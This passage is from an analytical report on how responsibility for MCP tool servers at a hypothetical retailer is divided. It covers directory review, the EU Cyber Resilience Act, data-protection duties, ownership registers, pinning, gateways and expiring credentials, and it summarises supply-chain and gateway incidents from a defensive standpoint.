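OpenAI checks publishers' identities and reviews plugins, which can include MCP servers, before publishing them in its directory. According to Drio's *10 Things OpenAI Doesn't Tell You About Submitting a ChatGPT App*, a software vendor's guide, developers must also place a code on their website to prove they control the domain. Anthropic doesn't require this proof for its directory, but developers must confirm that they own or control the addresses their software connects to.

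The two companies also handle later changes differently. OpenAI picks up changes to a listed server automatically and makes eligible ones available once they pass automated checks. These checks could catch a suspicious tool description, but would be less likely to catch a change to a remote server's code that leaves the description the same. When a provider changes the address in Anthropic's directory, existing users stay connected to the old one until they remove the connector and add it again. This protects them from being silently redirected to a stranger's server, but leaves them exposed if the provider later lets the old domain expire.

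Companies can also connect servers that aren't in a directory. For these, Anthropic advises users to review permissions carefully, connect only to organisations they trust and watch for unexpected behaviour. The retailer's refund server would be in this group because it is private and Anthropic's directory excludes software that transfers money unless Anthropic has agreed in writing. Anthropic therefore probably wouldn't review the server that can do the most direct financial damage.

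Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Foundry, a platform for building agents, similarly said that the company hadn't tested or verified third-party remote servers and wasn't responsible for customers' use of them. Microsoft is more careful with its own servers. Dhamsania reports that it issues short-lived tokens with minimal access, even for traffic that never leaves the company.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

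The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, places most of its duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The Act covers software that connects to a device or network if someone supplies it in the EU as part of a business, even if it is free.

| Role | Main duties |
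|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design the product securely, handle flaws during a support period that is normally at least five years, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| Open-source steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and do some reporting; the Act's fines don't apply |
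| Volunteer who publishes open-source software without making money from it, or contributes to someone else's | None |

The Act also requires a manufacturer to take due care when it chooses components made by others, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer where appropriate. A company that sold a help-desk program containing the retailer's document converter, for example, would have to deal with a flaw in the converter even if the volunteer never replied. The disputes over Anthropic's SDKs and its archived SQLite server were also about who must repair shared code. For commercial products, the Act makes the seller responsible for much of that work.

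Whether the Act covers a tool server depends partly on how the owner supplies it. A local package that a company sells in the EU is fairly clearly covered. A hosted service is covered only as part of a product, and only if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. If the mail vendor sells a phone app, the service that delivers mail to the app is probably covered. A separate MCP server that only lets customers' agents read their mail may not be, because the app works without it. A vendor with nothing for customers to install may fall outside the Act, although another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security duties for many cloud providers. The retailer's refund server is probably not covered either, since the retailer doesn't supply it to anyone.

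Under the timetable adopted in 2024, reporting duties take effect before the other main duties. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under several EU laws, which would simplify filing but leave the manufacturer responsible for reporting.

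These reporting duties cover products already on sale. Most of the Act's other duties start 15 months after the reporting duties, on December 11, 2027. During those 15 months, the Act can require a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw without requiring a fix.

Data-protection law applies more directly to the retailer. Under both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, a company that decides how and why to use personal data must protect it and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that handles the data on the company's behalf must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. If someone used the departed engineer's password to copy past orders, the retailer would have to answer for its security even though no employee owns the server. The law doesn't specify which employee should cancel the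 password, so the retailer has to decide that itself.

### Advice from governments

Two voluntary official frameworks come closer to addressing who is responsible for a whole agent. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, asks organisations to divide responsibility among decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends agreeing on responsibilities with outside suppliers, for instance in contracts. In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) predates MCP, but its recommendations are compatible. It advises organisations to document roles, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan for failures in third-party technology.

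The US National Security Agency issued guidance on MCP in May 2026. Dhamsania cites a comparison of that guidance with ten MCP risks listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Only two of the ten involve text that an agent reads. The other eight, including credentials and identity, are in infrastructure, and Dhamsania writes that the protocol places no built-in constraints on it. That claim is too strong, because the article's own list of revisions includes constraints on tokens. It is more accurate for servers that don't use the optional authorisation rules.

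According to Dhamsania, the agency and Microsoft both favour handling identity, permissions and audit logs in a layer in front of all the servers, so that each server's developers don't have to do it separately. A company that follows this advice also needs a team to run the layer.

### Duties at the retailer

Applied to the six servers, the outside rules cover the commercial vendors best.

| Task | Rule and its force | Who has the task |
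|---|---|---|
| Reject tokens issued for another server | MCP specification; required of servers that use its authorisation rules | Mail vendor |
| Ask for consent before a tool call | MCP specification; advice | Agent team |
| Check a server before connecting it | Registry terms; advice | Whoever admitted the server |
| Accept and investigate reports of flaws | Anthropic's directory terms; a contract | Ticketing and mail vendors, if listed |
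| Report an exploited flaw within 24 hours | Cyber Resilience Act; law | Ticketing and mail vendors, if the Act covers their servers |
| Protect customers' data and report breaches | Data-protection law | The retailer as a company |
| Repair the warehouse and refund servers | The retailer's own arrangements | Data team and finance engineers |
| Repair the document converter | None | Nobody |
| Repair the database server and cancel the old password | Data-protection law, but only for the company as a whole | Nobody |
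| Review a server again after it changes | Anthropic's advice to watch for unexpected behaviour | Nobody |
| Look for dangerous combinations of servers | Voluntary guidance on managing risk | Nobody |
| Stop the whole agent | Voluntary guidance on assigning roles | Nobody |

The warehouse and refund servers have good owners, though few of the outside rules mention them, because the retailer assigned those teams itself. It could assign the last four tasks the same way without waiting for a regulator or a vendor. The converter is harder. The agent team could agree to patch its own copy, but it would then have to merge in the volunteer's later changes or go without them. Paying the volunteer for support would give the retailer a contractual right to repairs. If the volunteer supplies the software in the EU, however, payment might also turn a hobby into a commercial activity under the Cyber Resilience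 Act, with legal duties that one person may not want.

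## What reduces the harm from divided ownership?

The retailer can make its vendors' and volunteer's servers easier to look after together, even though it can't put the people who run them under one manager. The available remedies help with different parts of that work.

| Remedy | Patching | Keeping permissions as approved | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership register | Shows who should install a fix | Records what someone approved | Gives a contact and a way to shut the server off |
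| Private registry | Shows which versions are in use | Keeps out servers nobody has checked | Lets the company withdraw a server |
| Pinning | Can delay fixes | Blocks or flags changes | Preserves a known version to go back to |
| Gateway | Can block a vulnerable tool until a fix arrives | Checks every caller | Provides one log and one place to cut off access |
| Expiring credentials | No direct help | Ends access that nobody renews | Limits how long a stolen credential works |
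| Automated owner-finding | Suggests who should get a report | Little direct help | Suggests whom to call |

No published study appears to have compared a company's tool servers before and after it adopted any of these remedies. The evidence consists of designs, one test of finding owners, and incidents in which a remedy either helped or was itself the problem.

### An ownership register

An ownership register lists each server with the people who answer for it. Many companies already have owner fields in their inventories, but *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that people fill these in by hand and they go out of date. The organisation in that study didn't use the standard owner tags.

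A useful entry has to work for someone who has never heard of the server and is reading it during an incident. Suppose the retailer's database team agrees to take over the server that the departed engineer left behind. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Server | Order database server (internal); looks up past orders for the support agent |
| Owner | Priya Nair, database team; accepted December 1, 2026, with two days a month for the work |
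| Backup owner | Tom Adeyemi, agent team; can disconnect the server without Priya's account |
| Incident contact | Database team's on-call rotation, then the agent team's |
| Source of fixes | None, because the original project is archived; Priya checks its dependencies weekly |
| Approved version | Hash of the reviewed code and hash of the live tool list |
| Approved tools | `find_order` only |
| Approved access | Read orders and deliveries; no bank details |
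| Credential | Used by this server alone; lasts 24 hours and renews automatically until the review date |
| Shut-off procedure | 1. Remove the server from the host's configuration and restart the host. 2. Cancel the credential in the database. 3. Run a test query and check that it fails. 4. Tell the support department to look up orders by hand. |
| Who may order a shut-off | Either team's on-call engineer, without asking a manager |
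| Contact for a data breach | The retailer's data-protection lead, immediately |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or sooner if an owner changes jobs or the tool list changes |

The retailer could report that 100% of its servers have owners simply by typing a name into every entry. These measures would be harder to satisfy on paper:

- the share of owners who confirm their entries within a week of being asked
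- how long it takes someone to answer an unannounced test call at the weekend
- how long a practice shut-off takes, from the decision to the first refused query
- the number of servers that appear in hosts' configuration files but not in the register
- the age of the oldest available security fix that nobody has installed

A practice shut-off can also expose mistakes in the entry. If the test query still works after step 2, the server has another working credential, possibly the departed engineer's password.

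### Finding owners automatically

Gilat and colleagues at Sola Security, a security company, built a system that identifies the owner of a cloud resource, such as a database or a certificate, from the records employees leave as they work. The system first learns an organisation's habits by having a language model propose rules, such as that a certain tag names a code repository and that the people who change that repository work on the resource. Ordinary code then tests each rule on the organisation's data and keeps it only if it leads to real people. For each resource, an agent follows these leads through tickets, code changes, audit logs and staff directories. An automated account never counts as an owner, so the agent looks for the person whose ticket or code change triggered it.

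The system returns several people for each resource and grades their connection to it. In the evaluation, stronger connections count for more.

| Connection | Example for the retailer's warehouse server | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | An engineer whose name is in the server's tags | 1 |
| Direct work | An engineer who maintains the server | 1 |
| Indirect work | The administrator of the cloud account it runs in | 0.5 |
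| Relies on it | An employee who reports errors while using it | 0.25 |
| Peripheral | Someone whom a ticket mentions once | 0.1 |

If nobody works directly on a resource, indirect work has a weight of 1. If the resource has an explicit owner, the weights fall to 0.75 for direct work, 0.25 for indirect work and zero for the weaker connections.

Gilat and colleagues tested the system on 100 resources of 50 types in one organisation. They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that had access to the live systems but no preparation. They pooled the names from both, and a language model checked the evidence for each.

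Weighted recall is the share of the verified owners' total weight that a system found. Weighted precision is the weight the system found divided by the number of people it named who were either verified or rejected. Suppose a server has two direct workers, with a weight of 1 each, and one indirect worker, with a weight of 0.5. A system that names one direct worker, the indirect worker and a wrong person has a recall of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Its precision is 1.5/3, or 50%, even though two of its three names were right.

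| Result | Sola's system | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted recall | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| Weighted precision | 86.6% | 77.4% |
| Resources with at least one verified owner | 99 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Explicit owners found | 47 of 49 | 48 of 49 |
| Direct workers found | 131 of 141 | 53 of 141 |
| People with weaker connections found | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The general agent did as well as Sola's system when a resource carried its owner's name, but Sola's system was much better at finding people who had built or changed something without putting their name on it. The difference in precision comes almost entirely from the weights. If every name counts equally, 94% of the names from Sola's system were right (198 of 210), compared with 93% for the general agent (130 of 140).

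The recall figure is probably too high, because the pool includes only people found by at least one of the two systems. Sola's system supplied 198 of the 230 verified names, so it was largely graded against its own answers. If both systems missed another 70 owners, the unweighted recall of Sola's system would fall from 86% to 66% and the general agent's from 57% to 43%, so the ranking would probably stay the same.

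Other choices may have favoured Sola's system. Its makers defined ownership and set the weights, but didn't give the definition to the general agent, which may have stopped looking once it found a named owner. The judge used the same language model as both systems. Its verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 23 borderline cases, but they didn't run a larger comparison with human judges. The organisation was also small, with 73 people in its staff directory, and finding the right engineer among tens of thousands would be harder.

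The results suggest a good way to draft a register of tool server owners. As with Facebook's Ownesty, a suggested owner still has to agree, and vendors' internal records are unavailable.

### Private registries and pinning

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends letting employees install servers only from a private registry, which is a company's own catalogue of approved servers. Security staff would review each server's code, dependencies and data handling, then pin it to the reviewed version. Every update would need the same full review.

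They also recommend a list of permitted tools for each role. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most agents need only a few. If a server adds a tool that isn't on the list, the user should get a clear message that an administrator has to approve it. New tools would then need an administrator's approval even on hosts set to run every tool without asking the user.

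Errico and colleagues don't measure how well any of this works, and one of them is employed by MintMCP, which sells a gateway. Fully reviewing every update could also leave security fixes waiting behind cosmetic changes.

An attack on LiteLLM shows what pinning can prevent. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies use to connect their applications to language models, and it can also connect those applications to tool servers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they got in after an API token was exposed in a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious versions searched each machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

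People downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. The official LiteLLM container image pinned its dependencies, so companies that ran it were unaffected, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute.

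The attack also shows why a register needs a backup owner. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that someone using the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, concluded that attackers had probably taken over the owner's accounts. A company that waited for the owner to confirm the problem might have responded too late.

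#### When a pin keeps a flaw in place

LiteLLM told users to pin to version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. This was sensible advice in March, but by the end of April attackers were exploiting a different flaw, which let strangers read the gateway's database and the credentials in it. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to stack.watch's *SQL Injection via Authorization Header in LiteLLM Proxy (v1.81.16-1.83.6)*. That range includes both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack. LiteLLM had checked those versions for malicious code, but such a check would not necessarily find coding mistakes.

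MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists the fix in version 1.83.7. A company that had pinned 1.82.6 in March and forgotten about it would have stayed exposed. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* (2026) cites the security company Sysdig, which saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after its disclosure.

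A cooldown is a milder alternative to pinning. The installer ignores any version younger than, say, three days, which gives other people time to find malware. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. It probably wouldn't have stopped the server that copied its users' email, because nine days passed between its malicious release and its entry in a public database of flaws. A cooldown can also delay security fixes, and three days is twice the 36 hours that attackers needed in April. PyPI therefore advises companies to scan for known vulnerabilities as well, so that security fixes can skip the wait. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default.

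Pinning offers less protection for remote servers. The retailer can pin the document converter to a particular file, but for the ticketing server it can pin only the address and the tool list, not the vendor's code.

### How much review would 50 servers need?

Suppose the retailer grows to 50 servers, all of them in the official registry and all changing at the registry-wide rates that Bharti measured. In any 30 days, 11.9% of servers had a changed record, which gives

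50 × 0.119 ≈ 6 servers.

Descriptions changed at a rate of 2.04 a day for every 1,000 entries, which gives

50 × 30 × 2.04/1,000 ≈ 3 description changes to review.

The three changes may come from fewer than three servers, since one publisher may rewrite a description twice. The rate also includes new servers, which change the most. Only 3.3% of existing servers had a new description after 30 days, which is fewer than two in 50. Three changes is therefore probably too high an estimate for servers that the retailer has used for months.

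Bharti suggests rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and also checking the whole catalogue at regular intervals. Reviewing six changed records a month would take three hours, at half an hour each. Checking 50 servers every week means about seven checks a day, and software could do most of them.

These numbers count changes to registry records, not to the live tool definitions that the model reads. A publisher can change either without changing the other, so the retailer might have six changed records and no changed tools, or the reverse.

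It would do better to save each server's full tool list at approval and compare it with the new list every time the host connects. The host could then withhold any changed tool until someone has reviewed it. Even this misses some changes:

| Change | Registry record | Live tool list | Package hash | Test with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool's amount becomes a percentage | Missed, because the server is private | Caught | Not available | Caught |
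| The document converter drops the ticks | At most, a new version number | Missed | Caught | Caught, if the test form has ticks |
| The mail server moves to another company's machines | Caught, if the vendor updates the record | Missed | Not available | Missed |
| The ticketing vendor changes code behind the same description | Missed | Missed | Not available | Caught only if the test covers it |

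One form with a known set of ticks would have been enough to test the converter. The agent team could have run it through every new version in a few seconds and would have found the fault before any customer was overpaid.

### A gateway for every tool call

A gateway is a central service through which all of an organisation's tool calls pass. Before the one that Kumar and colleagues describe was introduced, each team decided who could call its server. Callers now identify themselves once, to the gateway. Employees with a browser use the company's normal login page, people working on a remote machine without a browser approve the login on another device, and automated jobs use the credentials of their own service accounts.

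After an employee logs in, the gateway keeps the OAuth token and gives the employee's application only a session identifier. When the application calls a tool, the gateway looks up the token, renews it if necessary and forwards the call. The tool server only has to check the token, using a library that all the teams share. For automated jobs, the gateway stores the key to the system behind the server and adds it to each call, so the job never handles the key.

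If an employee asks an agent to summarise unread mail, the gateway's token names the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. If that agent passes the work to another agent, the token names the second agent too. An investigator can then see who asked for an action and which program carried it out. The benefit would be smaller for the retailer's support agent, because a customer who writes in has no company login. The log would name only the agent, unless an employee confirmed the refund.

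The gateway also checks whether an employee may use a shared service account before it adds that account's credential to a call. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would get the account's full access. The system behind the tool still controls which records a caller may read.

When an employee leaves, the company can revoke their access at the gateway instead of contacting every server team. This works only if the servers and the systems behind them refuse calls that don't come through the gateway. The departed engineer's password would still open the retailer's order database if the database accepted direct connections.

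Kumar and colleagues report that one query of the gateway's log was once enough to find, for a security review, what every agent had done for every user in the past month. This is an advantage over the separate logs the gateway replaced. But the paper is a description of the architecture by the people who built it. It gives no figures for incidents, response times or excessive access before and after the change, so it can't show how much harm the gateway prevented.

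A gateway also has no effect on calls that don't pass through it. The retailer's document converter runs on the same machine as the host, so its calls would bypass a central gateway unless the retailer moved it to a shared server. For similar reasons, the InfoQ article *Securing MCP in Production* argues for controls beyond the gateway, including limits on how servers run and what they can contact.

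### Attacks on gateways

Putting every credential behind one service makes that service worth attacking. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who broke into a company's LiteLLM gateway. They read passwords and keys from the gateway's memory settings, including its master key and its database address and password. They used these to copy the gateway's model settings and the keys it had issued to users. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and left themselves a way back in.

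Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered through the gateway's exposed interface. They probably combined a flaw in a feature for testing local tool servers with another flaw that let outsiders skip the login.

Other attacks targeted the connected servers. Corgea (2026) describes a flaw in how LiteLLM checked logins on its MCP routes, which could let outsiders reach the tool servers behind the gateway. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports a critical flaw in a competing gateway that affects deployments where the owner has left the management login switched off.

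Some gateways lacked an attentive owner. The security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). The figure covers only exposed gateways, and those that can't be reached from the internet may be better run.

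Whether a gateway is still worth having depends on how its security compares with that of the separately run servers. As an invented example, suppose each of 50 separately run servers has a 2% chance of losing its credential in a year. The company then loses one credential a year on average, and has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of losing at least one. If a gateway holds all 50 credentials and has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss falls to half a credential a year, but the chance of losing all 50 at once rises from practically zero to 1%. If the chance of a break-in were 3%, the gateway would increase both the average loss, to 1.5 credentials a year, and the chance of losing all 50 at once.

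Gateways can also fail. Errico and colleagues advise running spare copies and deciding in advance whether calls should stop or go through unchecked during a failure. The retailer could block refund calls while its gateway is down but still let the agent check warehouse stock.

Microsoft recommends protecting a gateway as one of a company's most sensitive stores of secrets. That means keeping its management pages off the internet, giving each team its own key with a spending limit, and storing the underlying keys in a separate, dedicated service. The gateway also needs its own entry in the ownership register, listing people who have time to install its fixes within a day or so.

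### Credentials that expire

An expiring credential stops working unless a person or an automatic process renews it. If the departed engineer's password had been set to expire 90 days after its last renewal, it would have stopped working then, even if no one remembered it.

PyPI recommends short-lived tokens to people who publish packages. A stolen long-lived token can remain useful for months if nobody notices the theft. LiteLLM's maintainers switched to short-lived tokens after the March attack, and so did the maintainers of telnyx, another package hit in the same campaign.

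Token expiry does little against an attacker who acts quickly. In the Drift case, the attacker waited five days between entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account and exporting the support cases, so a token that expired after an hour might have prevented the export. It would not have helped if the attacker had taken everything on the first visit or could still get new tokens from Drift.

Expiry can also break things without anyone noticing, as happened when Equifax's monitoring certificate expired. If the retailer's database credential expired, the failure would be more visible because the agent could no longer look up orders. The register's automatic renewals end on March 1 unless Priya or Tom completes the review, so both of them and the agent team should get a warning two weeks earlier.

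### Owners without time or authority

A named owner may still be unable to fix a flaw. In Shi and colleagues' sample, maintainers had replied about most of the flaws that remained unrepaired. A vendor's survey of 300 security and IT professionals, cited by Gilat and colleagues, suggests that finding owners is only part of the work. About half of the respondents spent at least as much time coordinating repairs, which includes finding the owner, as analysing risks.

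Teams can be as short of authority as they are of time. Kumar and colleagues write that the hard part of their project was persuading every server team to use the gateway and the company login team to turn on a feature it had never needed. Without a senior manager's support, a gateway team might have built a well-designed service that half the company ignored.

The retailer's register entry lets an on-call engineer shut the server off without asking permission. The engineer could still hesitate if the support manager had complained about the last shut-off, so the support department should agree to the rule beforehand and take part in the practice runs.

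Time is harder to guarantee. Priya has two days a month, and the average repair in Shi's sample changed about 200 lines of code. She could probably manage one repair that size a month, but not three. If three were needed, she would need the right to tell her manager that the server is no longer safe to run, and the manager would have to give her more time, pay for a maintained replacement, or have the support department look up orders by hand.
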